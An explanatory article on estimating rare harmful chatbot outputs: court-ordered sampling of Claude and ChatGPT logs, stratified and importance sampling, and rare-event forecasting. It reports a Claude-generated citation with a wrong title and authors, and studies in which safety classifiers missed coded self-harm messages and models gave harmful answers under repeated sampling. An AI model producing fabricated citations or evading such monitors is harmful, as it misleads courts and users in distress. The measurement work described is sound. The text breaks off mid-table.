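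The court chose its margin from the range that both experts could accept. The publishers' expert, Buchan, had testified that anything from 5% to 25% was workable, and Chen had said 10% to 50%. Their ranges overlap from 10% to 25%, which corresponds to samples of roughly 1 to 6.4 million. Because 11.3% is an unusual margin to choose, the court probably started with a round sample size of 5 million and calculated the margin from it.

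### One assumed rate for many kinds of event

The publishers objected to using a single prevalence. They wanted to study several kinds of prompt and output, some much rarer than others, and argued in their submission that 1 million records would be too few for the rarest. This was their best argument, because a sample that gives a good overall rate can be almost useless for comparing subgroups. If one lyric request in ten led to the particular kind of output that mattered in court, Anthropic's sample would contain about six such cases, for a relative margin of error of roughly 80%. The court's sample would contain 30 (a margin of 36%) and the publishers' 147 (16%).

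They gave a weaker example when they said the sample should be able to capture events such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. If that happened once in 566 million records, a random sample of 24.5 million would have had a 4% chance of including it, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 1 million. Lawyers need a targeted search to find a particular incident.

Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves. Their amended complaint alleged that millions of Claude records contained the word "lyric" and that countless users had asked for lyrics, yet they now treated such requests as extraordinarily rare. The arithmetic partly supports Anthropic. A prevalence of 0.006% implies only about 34,000 lyric requests in 566 million records. If there had been 2 million, Anthropic's proposed sample would have contained about 3,500 of them, enough for a margin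 of error of 3.3%. But a record containing the word "lyric" may come from a user who wants help writing a new song, and the disputed outputs could be rare even if requests for existing lyrics were common.

Neither side had a good estimate of the rate of lyric requests. Chen assumed they were rare based on records that people had reviewed by hand during negotiations over search terms, and acknowledged that there was no pilot sample. A small pilot would have provided data for estimating the required sample size, though only within a wide range. For example, if 200,000 randomly chosen records had contained 12 lyric requests, the exact 95% interval for the rate would have run from about 0.003% to 0.010%, and an 11.3% margin would have required between 3 and 10 million records.

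The other objection to a large sample was the work of reviewing it. Chen argued that the benefits diminish as a sample grows, and that statisticians consider needlessly large samples an unethical waste of resources. At ten seconds a record, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read 1 million records, 14,000 hours for 5 million and 68,000 for 24.5 million. In practice, reviewers would filter the records by keyword or with a model and read only the likely matches, so review time would grow more slowly, though the filter would miss some cases. A larger sample also intrudes more on users' privacy, because it exposes more of their exchanges to the lawyers.

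Whether the extra precision is worth this burden depends on what is being estimated. For the total number of lyric requests in 566 million records, Anthropic's sample would have given a range of about 26,000 to 44,000, and the publishers' about 32,000 to 36,000. A legal argument is unlikely to depend on that difference. The publishers' sample would have added much more precision to estimates for rarer kinds of output.

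### Random records or chosen days

The parties also disagreed about how to select the records. According to Chen, the publishers had proposed taking them from a fixed set of calendar days before and after the complaint. Anthropic wanted every record in the six months to have an equal chance of selection.

Anthropic had the stronger argument. Chen pointed out that people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, that its user base was growing quickly, and that product updates or marketing campaigns could have changed behavior during the period. The days around the filing were especially risky to sample because the publishers' investigators may have been testing Claude then.

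Even if the publishers had picked 20 days at random, the large sample would have been much less precise than its size suggests. Suppose the daily rate of lyric requests varied with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its average. The variation between days alone would give a relative margin of nearly 9%, and ordinary sampling error would bring it to about 10%. The 24.5 million records would then be about as informative as 6 million spread over the whole period. If the lawyers had chosen the days, the result could also have been biased, and no formula would give the size of the bias.

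Random selection balances time, geography and subscription type on average whatever the sample size, and a larger sample reduces the chance imbalances that remain. Chen therefore went too far in saying that a sample of 1 million was large enough to neutralize differences in these factors. Anthropic's sample was also expected to contain only 60 lyric requests, too few to reveal much about any one group of users.

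The court ordered a random selection of 5 million records, half from September 22 to October 18, 2023, the day the suit was filed, and half from the following five months. The first period covers only 27 of the 183 days, so its records were almost certainly overrepresented, and an estimate for the full six months has to weight the two halves.

The split was useful for comparing Claude before and after the suit. At the assumed prevalence, each half would contain about 150 lyric requests, with a margin of error of 16%, so only a fairly large change would be detectable. If the first half contained 150 lyric requests, the second would need to contain about 118 or fewer for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

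### The 25% margin and a garbled citation

In paragraph 9 of the declaration, Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept a 25% relative margin for extremely rare events, and that peer-reviewed research extensively supports it. A footnote cited three sources. The first, an article in *The American Statistician* attributed to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, did not exist. The other two were a trial protocol for helping people with oral cancer stop using tobacco and a data report on an American waterway.

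The link in the footnote led to a real article, McGrath and Burke's study of confidence intervals for rare events. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained that a colleague had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers' manual check missed this error, along with wording errors in two other citations that Claude had formatted.

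The court called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination," but noted that the underlying article was real and that a person had found it. The judge struck paragraph 9 and said the episode undermined the credibility of Chen's entire written declaration, which was a factor in the ruling. The calculation behind Anthropic's 1 million records was in a different paragraph, which the judge did not strike.

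McGrath and Burke do support a 25% margin. Dukanovic quotes them as suggesting a relative margin between 10% and 50% for rare events. Below 10%, the required samples are likely to be "impractically large for many studies." Above 50%, estimates become imprecise and the intervals contain the true rate less often than they should. This fits the table of expected events, since a 50% margin corresponds to only about 15 events, and the normal approximation behind the sample-size formula becomes unreliable at much lower counts.

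The publishers' 5% was therefore outside the recommended range, but only for a practical reason. Medical researchers have to recruit each additional patient, whereas Anthropic already had the records on its servers. A 5% margin is statistically sound if someone has the resources to review the sample and a reason to want that much precision.

### Why "statistically significant sample" is a misnomer

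In its first order, the court asked for a "statistically significant sample," and both sides kept using the phrase. But only a test result can be statistically significant, which means that the difference or effect it shows would be surprising if chance alone were at work. The same records may give a significant result when used to test one hypothesis and not when used to test another.

Chen made this objection in a footnote, and took the court to mean a "representative" sample, large enough to estimate the prevalence accurately. That reading is closer, but it still combines two properties. Random selection makes a sample representative on average, and the sample's size determines how precise the estimate is. Ten million records from one holiday weekend would still be unrepresentative. A random sample of 1,000 records from the six months would be representative, but it would probably contain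 no lyric requests.

The wording mattered because the court barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample was not a statistically significant representation of the six months. An auditor can avoid the confusion by requesting a random sample and specifying which logs to draw it from, which event to measure, and the margin of error.

### What the parties did with the records

Anthropic also produced about 15,000 records that it found by searching the same six months for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers said these were not a sample "in any sense," and that nobody could extrapolate from them to Claude's traffic as a whole. They were right, because a keyword search doesn't produce a random sample. The publishers still planned to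 use the records as examples of infringement involving real users, and a targeted search is a good way to find such examples.

Another problem with the random sample was that it could include the publishers' test prompts. The publishers had already turned over 4,659 records from their investigation. If all of those were among 566 million logged records, a simple random sample of 5 million would contain about 41 of them, compared with 300 expected lyric requests. The number could be much higher if the publishers concentrated their testing in the weeks before the suit, which the court's split sampled more heavily. The court ordered the publishers to state how many of their own prompts were in the sample, and how many of these had produced lyrics. Their undisclosed prompts led to a separate dispute. Watchdogs that test a chatbot and later obtain its logs should remove their own traffic for the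 same reason.

The parties also disagreed about which outputs to count. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling that required the publishers to break their results down further, into positive results, disputed results, cases where Claude's guardrails had worked, and other non-infringing outputs. The disputed results included lyrics that Claude had allegedly made up. If 60 of the 300 expected cases were disputed, excluding them would lower the estimate by 20%, nearly twice the court's margin of error.

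The 5 million records have played little visible role in the case since then. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers based their argument that Claude's outputs infringed copyright on their own investigation, in which Claude produced verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs. They argued that copies delivered to an investigator are enough to establish infringement, which would make it unnecessary to estimate how often ordinary users received lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that they also cited examples from Anthropic's records, but gives no rate. The most specific public figure for how often users asked for lyrics therefore seems to be the 0.006% that the parties assumed before anyone drew the sample.

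### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news organizations suing OpenAI won access to a larger sample. In *Order* (2025), US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang directed OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT logs after removing identifying details. OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing them. Wang found that OpenAI had failed to explain why this work and the existing protective order were not enough to protect users' privacy.

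The Claude dispute influenced the OpenAI case. OpenAI had defended its earlier sampling proposals by citing the use of Cochran's formula in the Concord case. Cochran's formula replaces E × p in the formula above with an absolute margin e, giving n = Z²p(1 − p)/e². Wang replied that OpenAI had not explained why a later ruling in the Concord case, which gave the publishers all 5 million records, should not also guide the court.

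At a prevalence of 0.006%, a simple random sample of 20 million logs would contain about 1,200 events, giving a relative margin of error of 5.7%. The same sample could measure an event as rare as three in a million with a relative margin of 25%. If it contained no cases, the upper bound on prevalence would be about one in 6.7 million by the rule of three.

Those figures would apply only to the consumer logs that OpenAI had retained, from which the sample was drawn. They would not cover business accounts or deleted conversations, and the news organizations had already raised concerns about lost evidence. OpenAI's unit of measurement may also differ from Anthropic's. OpenAI's earlier proposals concerned conversation data, and if each log is a whole conversation, a rate per log is not comparable with Claude's rate per answer.

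Courts can reduce the risk of deletion by ordering companies to keep records before anyone decides how many to examine. According to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026), a federal judge told Anthropic in July 2026 to preserve more than 500 million randomly selected prompts and outputs for the litigation over song lyrics, along with records from the same period that contained certain relevant terms. If the 500 million were prompt-answer pairs and 0.006% were lyric requests, the sample would contain about 30,000 such requests, enough for a margin of error of roughly 1%.

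## Stratified sampling of outputs

Few watchdogs can review 5 million records. If they review a simple random sample of a few thousand, nearly all of the sampled outputs will be harmless. Stratified sampling often provides more information from the same number of reviews. The auditor divides the population into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, multiplies the harm rate in each sample by the size of its stratum, and adds the results to estimate the total number of harmful outputs.

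### Adding up the strata

Suppose a log contains 1 million outputs. A screening classifier, such as a small model or a keyword filter, flags 10,000 of them as possibly harmful. The auditor reviews 500 flagged outputs and finds 100 harmful, then reviews 2,000 unflagged outputs and finds one harmful.

| Stratum | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
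| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 179 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 495 |
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 101 | 2,495 | 526 |

If stratum h has N_h outputs, of which the auditor reviews n_h and finds a share p̂_h harmful, the estimated total is:

T̂ = Σ N_h p̂_h

Dividing by 1 million gives a prevalence of about 0.25%. The samples are independent, so their variances add:

Var(T̂) = Σ N_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h

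The standard error is the square root of this sum. (The finite-population correction would lower the flagged stratum's 179 to 174, and the calculations here leave it out.)

The unflagged stratum contributes 20% of the estimated harm but 88% of the variance. Its estimate depends on a single harmful output in the sample, which represents 495 in the stratum, and another sample could easily have contained none or two. The exact 95% interval for the unflagged total runs from about 12 to 2,750.

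The normal interval for the whole log, 1,460 to 3,530, is unreliable because one stratum has only one event. A better method starts with the exact interval for each stratum. It squares the distance from each stratum's estimate to its upper limit, adds the squares, and takes the square root to get the upper margin for the total. The lower margin is calculated the same way from the lower limits. The resulting interval is about 1,900 to 4,800.

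A watchdog that reviewed only flagged outputs would estimate that 2,000 were harmful, with an exact interval of 1,660 to 2,380. This is a sound estimate of the harmful outputs the classifier flagged, but it is too low for the whole log because it excludes those the classifier missed. Reviewing more flagged outputs would not correct this.

The unflagged sample also makes it possible to estimate the classifier's recall, the share of harmful outputs it catches. It caught an estimated 2,000 of 2,495, or 80%, but the interval for the misses implies a range of about 42% to 99%. Accuracy would be a poor measure on this log, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.75% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report recall and precision (the share of flagged items that break the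 rules) when EU law requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They recommend stratified sampling because estimating recall from a simple random sample takes too many labels.

### Dividing up the reviews

A simple random sample of 2,500 outputs from the same log would contain about six harmful ones. Finding six would give an exact confidence interval of roughly 880 to 5,200 for the total number of harmful outputs in the log. If the true rates in the two strata are 20% and 0.05%, the standard error of the estimated total is 998 for the simple random sample and 526 for the stratified sample. A simple random sample would need about 9,000 reviews to reach the same standard error as the stratified sample.

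That gain depends on how the auditor divides the reviews. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of reviews, n:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the outcomes in stratum h, which for a yes-or-no label is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). S_h is 0.4 for the flagged outputs and about 0.022 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying by the stratum sizes gives 4,000 and about 22,100, so the flagged stratum should get 383 of the 2,500 reviews.

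| Allocation | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Standard error of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 25 | 2,475 | 915 |
| Equal | 1,250 | 1,250 | 636 |
| Worked example | 500 | 2,000 | 526 |
| Neyman | 383 | 2,117 | 523 |
| Mostly flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 994 |

The auditor's split was nearly optimal. Spending 2,000 reviews on the flagged outputs, where reviewers find something in every fifth one, would throw away almost the entire benefit of stratifying. (If some reviews cost more than others, the auditor should divide each N_h S_h by the square root of the cost per review.)

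Neyman allocation requires the harm rates that the audit is meant to estimate. If the unflagged stratum's harm rate is at the lower limit of its confidence interval, the optimal number of flagged outputs to review is about 1,330. At the upper limit, it is about 180. The standard error changes little near the optimum, so a rough guess is usually good enough. Guessing that the unflagged stratum contains no harmful outputs is a serious mistake, however, because the formula then assigns it no reviews.

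### Weights for unequal chances

The same estimate can be calculated by weighting each reviewed output. A flagged output had a 500 in 10,000 chance of selection, so each one reviewed represents 20. An unflagged output had a 2,000 in 990,000 chance, so each one reviewed represents 495. The total is 100 × 20 + 1 × 495, which is again 2,495.

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which works for any set of known selection probabilities:

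T̂ = Σ y_i / π_i

The sum is over the sampled outputs, where y_i is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and π_i is the output's probability of selection. An output with a 5% chance of selection appears in one sample out of 20 and counts as 20 when it does, so on average it counts once. The estimator is therefore unbiased, provided every output has some chance of selection. A flagged-only audit does not meet this condition because unflagged outputs have no chance of selection.

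Without weights, the auditor would report 101 harmful outputs in 2,500, or 4%, which is 16 times the weighted estimate. The figure is that high mostly because the auditor chose to review 500 flagged outputs. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label grievances in text, warns that a pooled score from an arbitrary mix of flagged and unflagged sentences "estimates no well-defined quantity."

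The court-ordered sample of Claude's logs needs weights for the same reason, since 2.5 million of its records came from the first 27 days and 2.5 million from the following five months. If the full log held 566 million records, spread evenly over time, the first period would contain about 84 million and the second 482 million. Each record sampled from the first period would then represent about 33 records, and each one from the second about 193.

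If requests for lyrics made up 0.010% of records in the first period and 0.005% in the second, the sample would contain 250 and 125 of them. The pooled rate would be 375 in 5 million, or 0.0075%, and the weighted rate would be 0.0057%. Over the whole log, pooling would give about 42,500 requests instead of 32,500. Claude's user base was growing, so the first period probably held a smaller share of the records than assumed here, and the pooled rate would be further off. Outsiders can't calculate the real weights because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic restrict its detailed query counts to the lawyers and keep its broader usage statistics confidential.

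Unequal weights can also reduce precision. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight. If traffic were steady and the rate were the same in both periods, the court's 5 million records would estimate the six-month rate about as precisely as 3.3 million equally weighted records. The relative margin of error would be about 14%, not the 11.3% that the court chose. That loss of precision was reasonable because the sample allowed a comparison of Claude before and after the lawsuit.

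### Screening classifiers in practice

Survey statisticians call a design two-phase sampling when an easy first step covers a large sample and a more laborious second step covers part of it. The estimate then includes sampling error from both phases, but the first phase often adds little. If the 1 million outputs in the worked example were a random sample from a much larger log, the standard error would rise only from 526 to 528 per million.

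Some researchers measure what a screen misses by also running the full classification on a smaller, unscreened sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Claude might undermine users' own judgment, used a small model to choose which conversations a larger one would classify. The researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations. The screen removed 78% of all conversations, including about 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe. A count of 880 such conversations after screening would suggest about 1,000 before it. That correction applies only to conversations like the 5,000 tested, and the screen could miss a rarer kind of harm more often.

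If a model does the reading, the sample of unflagged outputs can be very large. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of a pregnant person. A keyword filter flagged 6,840, and a model read all of those plus 499,306 of the rest. After adjusting for the model's errors, they estimated 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The interval is narrow partly because each unflagged report in the sample represented only about ten unflagged reports, compared with 495 in the worked example. A watchdog could also have a model read that many chatbot outputs, but it would have to correct for the model's false alarms.

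Human review leaves a much larger gap between the number of failures found and the number that could exist. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Slingshot AI, examined 20,000 conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's own safety classifier had detected 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They found three in which a user disclosed self-harm and the chatbot gave no crisis resources. Clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 and found no such failures. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, or 100 conversations, so the audit could not rule out several dozen failures beyond the three it found.

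The researchers also give a much lower upper bound of about 5.5. The judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, so the lower 95% limit on its recall is 54%, and 3 divided by 0.54 is about 5.5. But this assumes that the judge detects the chatbot's failures as easily as other risky conversations, and they may be harder to detect. One user described self-harm in a private code of shapes and colors, and the safety classifier missed the later messages that used only the code. The judge and the chatbot could easily misinterpret such language too. The bound of 100 is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge.

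### When a stratum has no harmful outputs

In the worked example, an auditor who reviews 2,000 unflagged outputs has a 37% chance of finding none harmful, even if the true rate is 0.05%. The estimate for that stratum is then zero, and so is its estimated variance. Finding no harmful outputs in the stratum therefore makes the audit look more precise, because the normal interval for the whole log shrinks to about 1,650 to 2,350.

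The exact upper limit for the empty stratum is about 1,820 harmful outputs. Combining it with the flagged stratum's interval as before gives an interval of 1,660 to 3,860 for the whole log. An auditor should always include empty strata in the calculation.

Several empty strata create the opposite problem if the auditor adds up their upper bounds. Suppose the auditor had split the unflagged outputs into ten equal strata, reviewed 200 in each, and found nothing. The rule of three gives each stratum an upper bound of 1,485, for a sum of 14,850. But the total could be that high only if all ten samples were unlucky at once. When every stratum in a group is empty, the one-sided upper bound on the group's total is about three times its largest weight. Here that is 3 × 495, or 1,485, the same as without the split.

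### Which strata help

Outputs can be divided by language, topic, date, model version or type of user, but for a rare harm, most of these divisions make the overall estimate only slightly more precise. Suppose half of the outputs are in a language with a harm rate of 0.1% and half are in one with a rate of 0.5%. Sampling the two in proportion to their size reduces the variance by only about 0.1% compared with a simple random sample. Neyman allocation, which gives the second language 69% of the reviews, reduces it by 13%. The screening classifier in the worked example helps far more because it puts 80% of the estimated harm into 1% of the outputs.

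Stratifying by language or model version is most useful for getting a usable estimate for each one. If 2% of outputs are in Swahili, a simple random sample of 2,500 contains about 50 of them, and finding no harm in those 50 gives an upper bound of 6%. Reviewing 500 Swahili outputs instead lowers the bound to 0.6% if none are harmful. Language also affects who can judge an output. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the company sent its samples to reviewers across different languages and regions because hate speech depends on cultural context.

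Stratifying by date or model version helps when a system changed during the period, since an overall average can hide a sharp rise after an update. User type may matter even more, but outsiders often can't see who wrote a prompt. To use any of these variables, the auditor has to know how many outputs each stratum contains.

Auditors can choose strata after looking at the outputs, but should do so before reviewers label them. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) covers this for essays scored by both a language model and people. Researchers may build strata from the text and the model's predicted scores, but not from the human scores they are trying to estimate.

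Choosing strata after labeling can greatly raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the sample's one harmful unflagged output was also its only Welsh output. If the log contains 100 unflagged Welsh outputs, making Welsh a separate stratum changes that output's weight from 495 to 100, and the estimated total falls from 2,495 to 2,100. If the log contains 2,000, the estimate rises to 4,000. An auditor who had planned a Welsh stratum in advance would have sampled more than one output from it.

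### Measured savings

Savings in recent AI evaluation experiments have been smaller than in the worked example. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer each benchmark question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the answers disagreed, then used the small model's consistency to decide how many of a larger model's answers to grade in each group. This matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks. In one comparison, sampling in proportion to stratum size lowered the mean squared error by about 9%, their allocation lowered it by 16%, and an allocation using the true standard deviations lowered it by 17%. These were exam questions that models often get wrong, so there was less to gain from concentrating the grading on a few of them.

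Unequal allocation can be less accurate than proportional allocation if it relies on a bad guess about where the variation lies. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether each answer was supported by its cited evidence. They divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic judge's score and used the scores to approximate Neyman allocation. Compared with proportional sampling, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the automatic judge scored the answers in its top stratum as almost certainly supported, so the method cut that stratum's reviews from 25 to five, even though people had found only 77% of the stratum's answers to be supported.

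They recommend proportional sampling as a starting point. This works well for common outcomes, but in the worked example it would give the flagged stratum only 25 reviews and lose most of the benefit of stratifying. An auditor of rare harms needs unequal allocation, with a large minimum number of reviews for outputs the classifier does not flag.

A pilot sample can improve how reviews are allocated across strata but may bias the estimate. If the pilot finds no harm in a stratum, the auditor assigns few further reviews there, and the estimate stays low. If it finds a lot, the auditor reviews more, and the estimate moves back toward the true value. Simply pooling the pilot and later labels therefore tends to underestimate a rare harm. When Liu, Zou and colleagues pooled labels this way, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. The auditor can avoid this bias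 by fixing the allocation before the final sample and leaving the pilot labels out of the estimate, though this makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

The most relevant results for rare harms come from social media. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The company gives each item its own selection probability, based on its views multiplied by a risk score, instead of using a few strata. A small minimum keeps low-scoring items eligible. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year. In three policy areas, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violating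 items as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

The weights add variance, so this doesn't mean Pinterest needs 6 to 11 times fewer labels. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by the risk score nearly quadrupled the share of violating items in the sample and made the interval 46% narrower, about the same narrowing as 3.4 times as many labels would give. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a violating item with a low score is then very unlikely to enter the sample and gets a huge weight if it does.

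Pinterest monitors Kish's effective sample size for this reason, along with the number of violating items found. It needs both because Kish's formula measures how uneven the weights are and ignores how much harm the classifier has concentrated in the flagged stratum. In the worked example, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 2,040, although the 2,500 reviews are as informative as 9,000 random ones.

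## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Stratified sampling reduces the number of outputs to review when a log already contains the harmful ones. An auditor without a log has to generate responses, and a rare harm may never appear in them. At a rate of one in 10,000, 500 responses contain 0.05 harmful ones on average, so about 95% of such audits find nothing. Estimating that rate to within 50% of its value takes about 150,000 responses, and estimating it to within 10% takes 3.8 million.

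Researchers have adapted methods from physics and engineering that can estimate such rates from far fewer responses than direct counting would need. All of them rely on something besides counting, such as a second model, a score for near misses or an assumption about how quickly cases become rarer as they get worse. If that additional input is wrong, the estimate can be off by a factor of a thousand and still look precise.

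### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the auditor draws responses from a different model that produces harmful output more often, then corrects for the difference. If the model under audit (the target) would write response x with probability p(x), and the less safe model would write it with probability q(x), the response gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). For k responses drawn from the less safe model, the estimated harm rate of the target is:

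p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. A response that the less safe model writes 2,000 times as often as the target model does counts as 1/2,000 of a response.

Suppose an auditor draws 500 responses from the less safe model and 100 of them (20%) are harmful, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.0005, or one in 10,000. If all 100 weights are equal, the standard error is 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million responses to reach the same precision.

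The weights are rarely equal, because small differences between the models' token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than under the other, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely. In the example, 99 of the harmful responses could have a weight of 0.0001 and the last one a weight of 0.0401. The average is still 0.0005, but the last response accounts for 80% of the estimate, and the standard error is also about 80% of the estimate. If the sample had missed that response, the auditor would have reported a rate of about one in 50,000.

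A kind of harm that the less safe model seldom produces is more dangerous because the results don't reveal it. Suppose the target also gives harmful instructions disguised as fiction in 3 of every 10,000 responses, but the less safe model does so in only 1 of every 100,000. About 99.5% of audits with 500 draws would contain no such story and produce an estimate of roughly 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 4 in 10,000. The rest would contain a story with a weight of about 30 and produce an estimate of 6%. The estimator is unbiased, but hardly any single audit comes close to the true rate.

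A common check is whether the weights of all draws, harmful and harmless, average about 1. That check would not help here, because the missing stories lower the expected average by only 0.0003. Taking some draws from the target itself is a better safeguard. If half come from the target and the auditor calculates the weights for the combined sample, no weight can exceed 2.

### Five models and 313 requests

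As with Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues found a gap between one response per request and 10,000 in the other four models they tested on the same 313 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, always the likeliest next token | 10,000 responses with ordinary randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
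| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one response but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

These results depend heavily on the accuracy of the judge, another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9%, which suggests the judge was more accurate than that. Even if all of Olmo's failures were false alarms, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one harmless response in 50,000, and that rate would explain only a small part of Llama's 74.0%. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's writing than on another's.

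The researchers then tested whether importance sampling could replace most of this work. With 1,000 responses per request from a less safe version of each model, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct responses. They report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. They also tried the method on harmless but leading questions, 20 meant to elicit flattery and 20 meant to elicit made-up facts. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

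They made this comparison only on requests where direct sampling had found some harm. Even there, the benchmark was imprecise, since 10 harmful responses in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The method's lowest estimates have no such check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, and an auditor would have to sample 200 billion responses directly to expect one harmful response. The 10- to 20-fold saving is therefore well supported for rates near one in 1,000, but estimates in the billionths and trillionths are best read as showing only that harmful responses are extremely rare.

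### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. It requires a score s that measures how close a response is to being harmful, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, where a response counts as harmful. With L₀ set below every possible score, the probability of harm is:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

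The auditor might start with 1,000 responses and set the first threshold so that 10% of them pass. The program copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, then randomly alters the copies, rejecting any change that takes a response back below the threshold. The alterations have to follow the model's own probabilities, so that the new set looks like a random sample of the responses above the threshold. The auditor then raises the threshold and repeats the process. After four steps with a 10% pass rate, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

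If the four sets of 1,000 were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need roughly 280,000 responses to match that precision. In practice the copies resemble one another, so each step needs many rounds of alteration and the saving is smaller. The method can also miss a response that is harmful in an unexpected way. Such a response may have no high-scoring near misses, and the program would then discard everything that could have led to it.

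A related method comes from the study of molecules. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete response, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They always keep an ending that raises the score and sometimes keep one that lowers it. They repeat this with stronger and weaker preferences for high scores, then combine the results to remove the effect of those preferences. Because the model writes every ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation, so the method needs only the text.

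They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often the model would continue one sentence about a rhinoceros with text that was very hard to read. With about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct responses would use, the method measured events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Many of the extreme texts were near-endless repetitions of the syllable "ru." These do score as hard to read, but an auditor looking for a real harm could waste a whole token budget on such oddities.

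An auditor would need a considerable budget. The experiment used more than 400 million tokens for one prompt and one measure, which would cost more than $4,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The readability formula also gives a score that can rise in small steps. Because a label of harmful or harmless has only two values, an auditor would need to replace it with a graded score, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100.

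### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The methods so far estimate the rate for a fixed prompt. A deployed model receives many different prompts, and a few may be far more likely than the rest to produce harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce harm.

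They first estimate the probability p of a harmful response for each test prompt. Then they convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of only three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. The score that one prompt in n exceeds then lies on a straight line:

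ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. In a simplified example with two points from a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these points −ln p falls by a third, and the straight line implies that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

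| One prompt in | −ln p | Harm probability of at least | Source |
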